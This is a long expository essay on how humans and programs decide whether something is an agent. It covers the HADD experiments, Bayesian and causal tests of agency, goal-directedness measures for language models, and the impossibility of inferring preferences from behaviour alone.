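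Some of the threats were weak. In one experiment, the comparison pictures, which included dirty toilets and cockroaches, made people as anxious as the pictures of guns and snakes. The basement was more effective, raising average anxiety from 1.80 to 2.82 on a five-point scale, but people who had been there were no more likely to hear voices than people who had walked through a virtual desert.

In all five experiments with walkers or voices, people leaned towards saying that nobody was there. With the shapes, participants leaned very slightly towards seeing intentions. They called 96.2% of the intentional movements intentional, along with 55.1% of the random ones and 10.3% of the mechanical ones. But the random shapes were programmed never to touch, so they may have looked as if they were avoiding each other.

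Maij and colleagues still saw some support for HADD, because people often raised false alarms, reporting agents or intentions in 26.1% of trials that contained none. But in the walker and voice experiments, people missed agents at a higher rate than they raised false alarms, so calling the detector "hypersensitive" seems wrong, as Maij and colleagues acknowledge.

They also discuss whether such experiments can test the evolutionary argument. Missing a dot walker, unlike missing a lion, has no consequences for a participant. Penalizing misses more heavily wouldn't solve the problem, because anyone who weighs consequences sensibly would then say "yes" more often, with or without an evolved bias. Ryan McKay therefore suggested to them that a test for a built-in bias should penalize the two errors equally. The experiments are better evidence against a distorted belief about how common agents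 are, or a fixed habit of saying "yes", than against a cautious response to real danger.

Another weakness was that the threats had nothing to do with the agents people were looking for. For example, being in a frightening basement gave people no reason to fear a voice reading out Dutch numbers. Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, corrected this by sending people into a foggy virtual forest and telling one group that the beings there were hostile and the other that they were neutral. They tried to make both groups expect the same number of beings. The forest was empty, and participants pressed a button whenever they thought they had detected someone.

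Among the 199 people in the final sample, those expecting hostile beings pressed the button 4.89 times on average, compared with 3.08 for the others. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = .060, where the usual threshold is .05). A further test couldn't rule out an effect large enough to matter. The experiment is therefore inconclusive, although according to its abstract the result "casts doubt on HADD conceptualized as a threat-triggered mechanism".

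People who reported more anxiety pressed the button more often in both groups. But they rated their anxiety after leaving the forest, so hearing imaginary footsteps may have made them anxious, rather than the reverse. The description also influenced what people imagined. Someone in the hostile group thought of Slenderman, a faceless monster from internet horror stories, while people in the neutral group imagined forest fairies.

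Most reports were of sounds, and only three described seeing a being. Some participants realised that they had mistaken the footsteps of their own virtual body for someone else's. *Linking Agent Detection of Invisible Presences to the Self* (Vehar, Potheegadoo and Blanke, 2022) describes a way to produce a similar mistake on purpose. A blindfolded person moves a device in front of them, and a robot touches their back in response. If the touch comes up to half a second late, healthy people can feel that somebody is behind them. Vehar and colleagues argue that felt presences arise mainly because people mistake signals from their own bodies for another agent. This mistake would require neither a bias towards agents nor a belief that one is nearby.

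### Andersen's explanation

Andersen thinks that people have no special device for over-detecting agents. He explains false alarms by predictive processing, a general theory of perception in which the brain constantly predicts what its senses will receive and revises its predictions when they are wrong. This process approximates the calculation in the example of the lion in the grass. When the senses are unreliable, the brain relies more on its expectations. Someone who bumps into an unseen object at night will probably feel a snake if they are in a snake pit and a stone if they are in a quarry.

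The same arithmetic explains much of the walker experiment. Suppose a noisy clip contains no walker, and a walker would be half as likely as scattered points to produce its dots. A person who believes that 75% of clips contain walkers starts with odds of 3 to 1 and ends with 3 to 2, a 60% chance of a walker, so they say "yes". A person who believes that 25% do starts with odds of 1 to 3 and ends with 1 to 6, so they say "no". If the clip is clear enough that a walker would be 20 times less likely than scattered points to produce its dots, even the first person ends with odds of 3 to 20, and both say "no".

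Signal detection theory gives the response bias that would minimise mistakes for someone who believed the stated percentage:

c = −ln(prior odds) / d′

For a person who believes 75%, this is about −0.55 when d′ is 2 and about −1.1 when noise has cut d′ to 1. For a person who believes 25%, it is about +0.55 and +1.1. Noise should therefore push the two groups apart, and it did. At the highest noise they were only 0.53 apart, less than the formula gives for people who fully believed the percentages. Perhaps the easier clips showed them that the true proportion was closer to half.

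The formula doesn't explain why noise made everyone more inclined to say "no". People who expected walkers in 75% of clips should have leaned further towards "yes" as the clips got noisier, but they did the reverse. They may have underestimated how much the noise was hiding, and reasoned that they would have noticed a walker if there had been one. Andersen's account could accommodate such a mistake about their own eyesight, but does not predict it.

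Andersen also objects that supporters of a dedicated device never specified how it works. It would have to be error-prone enough to make people detect ghosts, yet accurate enough for them to coordinate a hunt. He further argues that people make similar errors about things that aren't agents, and he proposed testing this by asking people in a misty virtual world to look for tumbleweed. His account predicts that they would report more imaginary tumbleweed in mist than in clear air, whereas a bias that evolved to find agents gives no reason to expect that.

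### The defenders' reply

People may process evidence as Andersen describes and still start with too high an estimate of the odds that an agent is present. *Evolved priors for agent detection* (2019), a commentary on his article, takes its title from this idea. Szymanek and colleagues explain in their forest study that evolution might have built in a "hyperprior" that raises the expected chance of meeting an agent when that agent could be dangerous. In *Explaining agency detection within a domain-specific, culturally attuned model* (2019), Sasaki and Cohen also defend a mechanism specific to agents, but one that culture adjusts.

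These replies show that Andersen's account of processing doesn't by itself rule out an evolved bias. Such a bias is also compatible with evidence that people respond to a stated base rate. Someone told that walkers appear in 25% of clips, and later that they appear in 75%, might expect them in 35% and then 85%, which is ten points too high each time. To find such a bias, researchers would need to compare how often people detect agents when nobody has told them what to expect with how often agents are really there.

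A high starting expectation might also come from experience rather than evolution. People live among other people and animals, and may learn that one of them usually caused an unexplained noise at home. That expectation would be accurate at home but would produce false alarms in an empty forest. Researchers can't easily distinguish a learned expectation from an inherited one in experiments with adults.

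HADD's defenders can also drop the prediction about fear. According to the forest study, a device might protect people from predators by always responding to ambiguous evidence, even when they don't feel threatened. But defenders would still have to explain why people in the walker and voice experiments leaned towards "no", even when the evidence was poor.

Expectation explains the evidence better than a default bias towards agents does. Researchers have changed people's answers by telling them how many agents to expect, but they have not found a general bias in most of the tasks that could measure one. A smaller bias, or one that appears only when the danger is real, remains possible.

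### What a designer would copy

A designer who accepted the original hypothesis would raise the prior odds of agent explanations in every situation, or make the learner try them before any others, as Guthrie thinks people do. Such a learner might still be useful, but these experiments are not evidence that people work that way.

On Andersen's account, the learner has to estimate how often agents appear in each setting and how reliable its data are, then rely more on the first estimate when the data are less reliable. It needs no separate part for over-detecting agents. It would expect people in an office and few on a glacier. It would also share a human weakness: if it trusted a false figure of 95% for the chance that people were present, it would detect them in an empty forest.

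A designer who preferred the hyperprior would raise the estimated odds of an agent only where one could do harm. The forest study is too inconclusive to show that people do this. A machine can be cautious while using accurate odds, like the walker who ran from a 10% chance of a lion.

The imaginary footsteps suggest a precaution that applies whichever account is right. A learner that acts on the world should keep track of the effects of its own actions, including delayed ones. Otherwise it may notice that something responds to its every move and conclude that someone is following it.

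## How a program can weigh an agent explanation against a mechanical one

A designer can raise or lower the odds of agent explanations only in a program that calculates those odds. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes a program that uses a thing's behavior to calculate the probability that it is an agent. The program needs only a record of what the thing could sense at each step and what it did next, with no information about its internal workings.

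The idea comes from Dennett's intentional stance. For example, Newton's laws directly predict the parabola a falling stone follows, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. AlphaGo, a go-playing program, contains a network that picks strong moves even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network would be a long list of arbitrary-looking numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is short and predicts a good deal. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

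### Two families of explanation

The program compares a family of devices with a family of agents. Each device is a rule that gives a probability for every possible next move, given what has happened so far. Multiplying these probabilities over the whole record gives the chance that this particular device would have behaved as the thing did. The program then takes a weighted average over all the devices:

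P(behaviour | device) = sum over devices of [weight of the device × P(behaviour | that device)]

It treats agents in the same way, except that each member of the family is a goal. For each goal, the program works out which moves would serve it best. It supposes that an agent usually makes one of those moves and sometimes makes a mistake:

P(behaviour | agent) = sum over goals of [weight of the goal × P(behaviour | an agent with that goal)]

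If the program starts with equal odds on the two families, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The averaging penalizes explanations that could fit anything. In a family with a rule for every possible record, each rule has little weight, so one that fits the actual record raises the family's average only slightly.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. A yellow triangle moves one square at a time. The agent family has four members, one for each balloon. The device family consists of rules that respond only to the triangle's last move and to whatever is in the square ahead. That makes 24 possible situations with four moves in each, and so about 280 trillion fixed rules. The program doesn't check them one by one. It learns as it watches, and predicts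 each move with probability

(times this move has followed this situation + 1) / (times this situation has come up + 4)

The first time a situation comes up, each move has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle then makes the same move each time, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 3/6, and so on.

Under the agent explanation, the triangle may make mistakes at an unknown rate, so the program averages over every error rate from 0 to 100%. Where two moves would serve a goal equally well, the program splits the probability between them.

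Orseau and colleagues reported the results as negative log likelihoods, which measure how surprising the record is under each explanation. If two scores differ by 2.3, the record is about ten times as likely under the explanation with the lower score.

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation scored 18.01 and the agent explanation 37.48. You can roughly reproduce the device score by hand. A tight circle produces four situations, each of which comes up about six times and always leads to the same move, so the formula above gives about 18. The agent explanation did worse than guessing each move at random, which would score 34.66, because running in circles doesn't get the triangle to any balloon.

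When the triangle headed straight for the magenta balloon, the device explanation scored 18.16 and the agent explanation 11.31, which means the record was about 940 times as likely under the agent explanation. The device explanation was still fairly good, because moving in straight lines is easy to describe without a goal. The agent explanation also scored better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, a trip that should have taken 36. Orseau and colleagues attribute this to how hard that balloon was to reach, which made up for the poor route.

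Finally, they had the triangle choose its moves at random for 100 steps. The device explanation scored 141.64 and the agent explanation 144.11, which makes the probability of an agent 0.08. Both did worse than random guessing, which would have scored 138.63, and the device explanation won only because it was slightly less bad. The agents that fitted best made the wrong move about 60% of the time.

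### Changing the prior

Orseau and colleagues gave the two families equal odds throughout. The calculation that follows is not theirs. It keeps their scores and changes only the prior odds, to see what an agent bias would do to the same program:

posterior odds of an agent = prior odds × e^(device score − agent score)

For the random walker, the difference in scores is −2.47, so the evidence favours a device by about 11.8 to 1. A program with a 95% prior for agents starts at odds of 19 to 1. Dividing 19 by 11.8 gives posterior odds of about 1.6 to 1, so the program assigns a probability of 0.62 to the randomly moving object being an agent.

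| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | P(agent) from a 1% prior | From a 50% prior | From a 95% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circled for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | under one in a million | under one in a million | under one in a million |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Headed straight for a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.91 | 0.999 | over 0.999 |
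| Took a long detour to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 0.999 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

The same bias makes no practical difference for the circling triangle. The evidence favours a device by about 285 million to 1, so the program would need prior odds of that size in favour of an agent just to rate the two explanations equally likely. For the random walker, a prior of 92% for an agent is enough.

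An agent bias therefore causes errors when the evidence is weak, meaning that the two explanations predict the record about equally well or equally badly. Even a long record can provide weak evidence, as with the random walker, which the program watched for four times as long as the circling triangle. More of the same behaviour will help only if one explanation keeps predicting it better.

Whether equal priors are neutral depends on the base rate. In the long grass, where a lion causes one rustle in a hundred, a 50% prior would be a strong bias toward agents. A program with the correct 1% prior would still give the triangle heading for the balloon a 0.91 probability of being an agent, compared with 0.999 under the 50% prior.

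The random walker is also a counterexample to Dobrev's rule that things whose behaviour is complex and hard to predict should be treated as agents. Nothing on the grid is harder to predict, yet it is better described as a device than as an agent. The rule works for AlphaGo's network, which is hard to predict mechanically, but only because supposing a goal makes it much easier to predict. Difficulty in predicting something is a reason to suppose a goal only if doing so improves the predictions.

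### Biases outside the prior

An engineer who checks only the prior may miss a larger bias in the choice of models. In one run, the triangle set off towards one balloon but turned towards another before reaching the first. This path looked very clumsy under the ordinary agent family, in which each agent keeps the same goal throughout. The agent explanation scored 92.14 and the device explanation 64.49 (lower is better), which at equal priors is about a trillion to one against an agent. Orseau and colleagues then let agents change goals occasionally, keeping the same path and the same prior. The agent score fell to 30.30, and the odds became about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent.

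People change their goals, so allowing for it is reasonable. But every such allowance lets the agent family explain more, so a designer who adds them only to that family will bias the comparison toward it.

The device family in this experiment also included only rules that responded to the last move and the square ahead, while the agent models used a full map with the position of every balloon. A simple homing device that always turned towards magenta would have predicted the straight run very well, but the family did not include one. "Agent" here means that a balloon-seeker predicted the path better than a device with such limited information did.

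A program could try to avoid such choices by including every possible device and every possible goal, an approach Orseau and colleagues also considered. A standard method writes each explanation as a computer program and gives an explanation of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. But a device can contain a general-purpose planner that takes a goal and works out the moves. Any agent can therefore be rewritten as a device by adding a fixed number of bits for the planner, much as Dobrev made the other players' rules part of the world. However long the program watches, the agent explanation's advantage can never exceed the factor set by those extra bits.

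The method also ignores how long each program takes to run, which a real observer has to consider. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest a "speed prior", which penalizes devices for computing time as well as length. However, this creates a hidden bias toward agent explanations. A device that contains a planner is penalized for all the planning it does, but an agent explanation is penalized only for stating the goal, because the observer works out the best moves separately and that computing time isn't counted. Orseau and colleagues write that with this prior "everything may look like an agent".

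Their correction counts the length ℓ of a goal twice, giving the goal a weight of 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ. For a goal that takes 10 bits to state, the weight falls from about one in a thousand to about one in a million.

The correction seems to target the wrong quantity. Agent explanations have an advantage because their planning isn't penalized, and the amount of planning has little to do with the length of the goal. "Win at go" is a short goal that takes an enormous amount of computation to pursue, so the correction is smallest where the advantage is largest. Penalizing agent explanations for the planning they use would address the cause directly. Orseau and colleagues offer the doubled penalty only as an example, and their gridworld experiments didn't test it, because the experiments gave the four balloons equal weight.

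They tried the method only on small grids, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out. That paper moves to more complex environments and looks for signs of goals inside the system as well as in its behavior.

### What would happen if its actions had other effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that *Agents and Devices* considers only what a system actually does. By that standard, you might conclude that a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe has the goal of stopping the water, because it does so very well. They add that the method has little to work with when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, because the choice is already as short as any explanation of it.

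"Discovering Agents" proposes asking what a system would do if its actions had different consequences, and defines an agent as a system that would change its behaviour. A firm that sets its price to make a profit would set a different one if its customers became more sensitive to price, but a rock in a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. If it steps right, its chance of getting the cheese is

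0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

A mouse that wants cheese has a 0.30 chance of getting it by stepping left and a higher chance by stepping right, so it steps right. A clockwork mouse that always steps right would make the same move.

To tell them apart, the experimenter changes the consequences and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. If the cheese is now on the right only 10% of the time, a mouse that wants it will start stepping left. The experimenter could instead keep the cheese usually on the right and make the floor so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. A mouse that wants cheese will again step left, to slide right. The clockwork mouse will keep stepping right in both cases.

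Further experiments can test why the mouse moves as it does. The experimenter can stop the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. The experimenter can also make the mouse's steps have no effect on anything. If its behaviour still changes when the cheese moves, something other than the consequences of its steps must be causing the change, so the test doesn't count those steps as decisions.

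Dobrev's god of suntan would do badly on this test. A god who sends clouds to spoil a holidaymaker's beach days should stop once the holidaymaker comes to prefer shade, but real clouds would keep coming at the same rate.

Kenton and colleagues proved that their procedure finds the right agents and goals, but the proof relies on strong assumptions. For example, agents must always choose what is best for their goals, and the experimenter must be able to change every relevant part of the world in a way that the agents can learn about. An experimenter may be able to make such changes in a simulation, but not to the real weather.

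Outside those assumptions, the procedure can miss agents or identify agents that aren't there. When a person and a robot pursue the same goal, it merges them into one agent. In another of the paper's examples, two agents each affect only the other's reward, and the procedure misses one of them. If the experimenter leaves a real agent out of the model, the procedure can mislabel the direct effects of that agent's decisions as decisions themselves. For example, someone who modelled a remote-controlled boat but not the child holding the controls could conclude that the boat was choosing its own course.

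The test's result also depends on what you count as part of the system. If an electrician rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would work as before, so it isn't an agent. But if the thermostat's designers had known about the change, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for most programs trained by trial and error. The training process adapts to consequences, but the finished program usually doesn't, because nobody is updating it any more.

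Language models complicate this because a model whose internal numbers are fixed after training can still change what it does if a user tells it that a button now deletes files instead of saving them. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because people can be told about such a change in words, and by that reasoning some finished language models would count as agents too.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on this causal approach. Its definition of "functional agency" also requires that a system can represent how its actions lead to outcomes.

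### Scoring a goal against chance

The causal test gives a yes-or-no answer, but agency may come in degrees. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a graded score called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better you can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

They use another mouse, which can tell whether the cheese is to its left or its right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. To work out what a cheese-seeking mouse would do, they consider mice at every level of success, from always getting the cheese to never getting it, and assume that each behaves as randomly as its success rate allows. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) The mouse that best predicts the real one goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average log probability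 for the real mouse's moves is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

A random guess scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, measures how goal-directed the mouse is towards cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

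The score depends on how hard the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues put a program on a windy grid with a cliff along one edge and widened its target from one square to four. Its score for reaching the target fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because an easier target can be hit in more ways, so hitting it is weaker evidence that the program was trying to. They also searched for the goal that best fitted the program's behaviour, without assuming it was the intended one, and the score for that goal stayed between 32 and 36. The program always headed for the nearest part of the target, so a goal of reaching only those squares fitted its behaviour better than its actual goal did. A method that looks for the best-fitting goal can therefore correctly detect that a program has a goal but misidentify it.

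Unlike *Agents and Devices*, this measure compares a goal only with random guessing and never with a device, which is a gap if it is used to detect agents. A toy mouse with a magnet in its nose would roll to a block of magnetised cheese every time and score the full 0.69. The causal test could distinguish the toy from a real mouse. If the floor carried each of them the opposite way from wherever it moved, a real mouse could learn to walk away from the cheese in order to reach it, but the toy would keep rolling towards the cheese and never arrive.

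MacDermott and colleagues discuss other limits. A system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if its own actions can count as its goal, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would mean little. The score may be misleadingly low if you leave out the system's actual goal. Two nearly identical systems can also get very different scores if one early difference takes them into different parts of the world.

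They also criticise the causal test because it requires someone to label parts of a model as "mechanisms", such as the rule for how the ice makes the mouse slip. The same mouse counts as an agent in a model with those labels but not in an equivalent model without them.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* questions how to specify an agent's goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. It might want cheese only with olives, and it is unclear whether that counts as wanting cheese. In a small grid, all of these goals may predict the same moves. The paper also adds a second mouse to the grid. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Modeling either mouse then requires modeling what it thinks the other is thinking, and the calculation quickly becomes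 unmanageable. This is a serious difficulty for any learner that looks for agents everywhere, because the more agents it posits, the more of this reasoning it has to do.

### Clumsy agents and useless keys

An agent that wants something but is bad at getting it can look much like a device. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, argue that earlier measures, including the two described above from 2018 and 2024, fail to separate how hard a system tries from how able it is. Their own measure asks how much of its ability a system uses:

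goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task, a language model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave slightly different readings each time. The researchers separately tested how well the model could measure a block. Suppose two random blocks would make a 15 cm tower, and the model would reach 18 cm if it used its full measuring skill. If it builds a 16.5 cm tower, halfway between the two, its goal-directedness is 0.5.

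Most of the models the researchers tested in spring 2025 scored below 1, often because the models didn't measure the blocks enough times. Those models are now well out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The method also relies on the observer already knowing the goal, because the researchers set it. It can distinguish a half-hearted agent from an incompetent one, but it wasn't designed to detect whether an agent is present.

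Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied the behaviour and internal representations of a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it steered to a goal square on a grid. In some grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first, which it did every time. The researchers then removed the door and left the key where it was. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In other grids, which had two equally short routes to the goal and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

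An observer who saw only these movements might think the model has a second goal, collecting keys. The model might instead collect keys out of habit, if keys in games and stories usually open something. These counts of moves can't show which explanation is right, so the observer's answer may well depend on their prior.

Arghal and colleagues also gathered a different kind of evidence by training separate programs to read information from the model's internal activity. These programs recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and plans for several moves ahead. The model's actions were broadly consistent with that map. This supports an agent explanation for its main task, because an agent acts on what it perceives, and a wrong move may be sensible if the agent's map is wrong. There is no such evidence for the random walker or the circling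 triangle, because Orseau and colleagues' program considers only inputs and outputs.

### Agency and the frame of reference

Each of these methods requires the observer to choose something first, such as a family of devices, a set of variables or a list of goals. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is unavoidable. It starts from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. The paper argues that an observer can't establish any of these four properties without a prior choice, and it calls the set of choices a reference frame.

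You could draw the boundary of a system around a person feeling their way with a stick, or around the person and the stick together. Whether an action comes from inside a system depends on which causes you include in the model, as Kenton and colleagues had already said of their own test. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of doing just that, so some further principle has to settle which goals count. A program that follows a fixed rule adapts if adapting means responding differently to different inputs, but not if it means changing the rule.

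The last of these choices explains why the tests give different results for AlphaGo's network, though both can be right about what they measure. Orseau and colleagues use the network as a clear example of a system that suits an agent explanation, because assuming a goal is such a simple way to predict its moves. By Kenton and colleagues' test, a network that has finished training is generally not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if its moves began to have different effects.

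Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof of their claim for later work. Their examples show that people have to make choices before they can identify an agent, but not that all the choices are equally good.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that agency would then be a property of someone's perspective and no longer an objective feature of the system. They look for a test that depends only on how a system processes information, and sort systems into three classes:

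- Class I systems react to their inputs and have no memory.
- Class II systems have internal states that carry some memory, but they transform information by fixed rules.
- Class III systems change their own rules as a result of what they have done.

Only Class III systems can be agents, they argue, though belonging to the class isn't enough to make something one.

Their examples suggest that the observer still has choices to make. They put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, but engineers call any control that switches fully on or fully off "bang-bang". The class of such a thermostat seems to depend on whether the observer's description of it includes an internal state. The test would also exclude AlphaGo's finished network, no matter how well a goal predicts its moves.

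*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) gives a different argument against the idea that agency is only a way of looking at things. The argument is that if describing a system as an agent is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining what it does, that is good evidence that the system really is an agent. This seems right, but "useful" has to mean that the description predicts the system's behavior better than the best available mechanical explanation does. Someone may find it useful to blame a god for cloudy weather even if doing so doesn't help predict it.

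Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power could be the basis for choosing a frame. *Agents and Devices: A Relative Definition of Agency* already comes close to this. It accepts that the answer depends on what the observer knows and can compute, then uses the evidence to choose between the available explanations. For the circling triangle, any reasonable prior gives the same result.

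The dependence on a frame also doesn't excuse a bad prior. Suppose a grid contains equal numbers of random walkers and triangles heading for a balloon, and two programs use the same devices, goals and map. The program with a 50% prior for agents will classify a random walker like the one above correctly. The program with a 95% prior will call it an agent, which is wrong by the standards of the frame both programs share.

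## How a false agent acquires goals and a mind

If a program mistakes a random walker for an agent, it has to decide what the agent wants in order to predict, help or resist it. It may then decide what the agent feels. Observation can't reliably check these decisions, because the same behaviour fits many different goals even when an agent is real.

### What the tumbleweed wants

You can't work out what people want just by watching what they do, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Behaviour also depends on the process that turns wants into actions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner. A perfectly rational planner always picks the action that best serves the goal, while a human one has biases and makes mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, which many combinations of goal and planner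 would produce.

Nothing in the proof requires a person. Suppose a camper in the desert is watching a tumbleweed, which could roll towards him, stay put or roll away. It rolls towards him. Here are three explanations, with the value that the tumbleweed would place on each action:

| Explanation | Roll closer | Stay put | Roll away | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It wants to reach the camper | 1 | 0 | −1 | Takes the action with the highest value |
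| It wants to avoid the camper | −1 | 0 | 1 | Takes the action with the lowest value |
| It wants nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | Rolls closer whatever the values are |

All three predict with certainty that the tumbleweed will roll closer. The likelihood ratio between any two of them is therefore 1, so the camper's odds should not change. Watching for longer can rule out particular combinations. If the tumbleweed later rolls away, for example, it wasn't a competent seeker of campers. But reversing both the goal and the planner in any remaining combination produces another that always makes the same predictions. The explanation that the tumbleweed wants nothing and just behaves this way can also fit any record of its behavior.

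If the camper only wants to know where the tumbleweed will go next, he can use any explanation that fits. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the result, compares this to physics, where it makes no practical difference which of two theories you use if they make identical predictions. But the choice matters if the camper wants to help, because something that wants to reach him would like him to stand still, while something that wants to avoid him would like him to move. Suppose the right response is worth 1 to the tumbleweed and the wrong one −1. If the camper guesses wrong, he does 2 points worse than he could have. If he tosses a coin, he averages 0, which is 1 point short whichever goal is the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show more generally that, whatever a helper does, there is some possible goal for which it falls short by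 at least half of the largest possible loss.

Changing the consequences of an action, as Kenton and colleagues propose, doesn't solve the problem. Their test could show that the tumbleweed doesn't adapt, but a mouse that hated cheese and always chose the worst way of avoiding it would adapt exactly as a cheese-loving mouse does. The test recovers the right goal only because Kenton and colleagues assume that agents choose what is best for them.

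### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

A preference for simplicity does little to rule out the silly idea that a tumbleweed rolling at campers wants to flee them and chooses the worst way to do it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both the goal and the planner. "Choose the best" and "choose the worst" are about equally long instructions, as are "be near" and "be far", so reversing both adds at most a few bits in any reasonable programming language.

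If each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, an explanation three bits shorter than its twin starts out eight times as likely. But this advantage comes from the choice of programming language, which might equally have favoured the twin, and observing more behaviour will not change it.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation works even less well for people. Any combination of goal and planner has to produce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. "She wants nothing and just acts like this" is barely longer than that description. "She wants to do exactly what she does" is about as short, and makes her perfectly rational. A sensible explanation also has to specify where she falls short of her goals and by how much. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected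 how much they would pay for goods. An explanation that treats this as a bias has to specify how strong it is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

A rule that prefers short explanations would therefore choose ones that nobody believes. This part of the argument is a conjecture, because Armstrong and Mindermann have no formal definition of a "sensible" explanation. They checked whether penalising computing time as well as length would help, and concluded that it would not.

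The tumbleweed, however, wants nothing, and a learner that preferred simple explanations would at least keep considering that possibility. A learner with a strong agent bias rejects it early and must then choose between a tumbleweed that likes campers and one that doesn't, with no evidence either way.

### What people assume about each other

An obvious reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that ordinary knowledge of people supplies the missing assumptions. People guess each other's goals all day and often agree. If someone reaches for a glass of water and knocks it over, nobody thinks they wanted to spill it.

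They accept that people make these judgements, and conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour. Some of these "normative assumptions" concern which goals are likely, and others concern what counts as roughly rational. This doesn't refute the reply, because both sides agree that something beyond the behaviour makes the inference possible, though they may differ over how much of it an engineer would have to spell out.

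Preference learning uses a formula based on one such assumption, that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This assumption rules out the twin with the reversed goal, but when people make the same mistake repeatedly, the program wrongly infers that they like the result. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in starting from this assumption and letting the model of the planner adapt to a person's systematic errors.

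Another option is to look inside the agent. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only an unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, think from his confidence that she will probably lose, and hope to flatter him by losing. She would make the same call with either of these opposite goals. If you could read her decision procedure, you could see whether it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or from Bob's manner and calls when they are bad. But you would first have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards. In practice, you could also watch her play when she knows what Bob is holding, but you would need ordinary assumptions about people to interpret what you saw.

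Those assumptions work for Alice because she is a person, though they vary even among people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When a learner imagines an agent, it has to supply the agent's goals itself, and it can base them only on what it knows about real agents. This is presumably why people imagine weather gods who take offence and like gifts.

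### Why the belief lasts

Whether experience corrects such a belief depends on what the learner does in the meantime. In 2009, the biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko modelled superstition as a bet. *Evolutionary reasons for believing in luck* (Mills, 2011) gives their example of a mouse that hears a rustle and dives underground in case it is a cat. Like running from a possible lion, diving makes sense if the chance of a cat, multiplied by the harm that diving prevents, exceeds what the mouse loses by diving. But once underground, the mouse, like the holidaymaker in the café, may never learn how often it was wrong.

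Kevin Abbott and Thomas Sherratt extended the model in 2011 to animals that learn over many trials. On each trial, the animal can do what currently looks best or what would teach it the most. Even an animal that balances the two perfectly can end up superstitious, especially if the ritual's downside is small compared with its apparent benefit and the animal already believed in the ritual. According to Mills, people who initially believe in a lucky charm tend to stop believing after more trials, but a doubter can also have enough good days over those trials to start believing.

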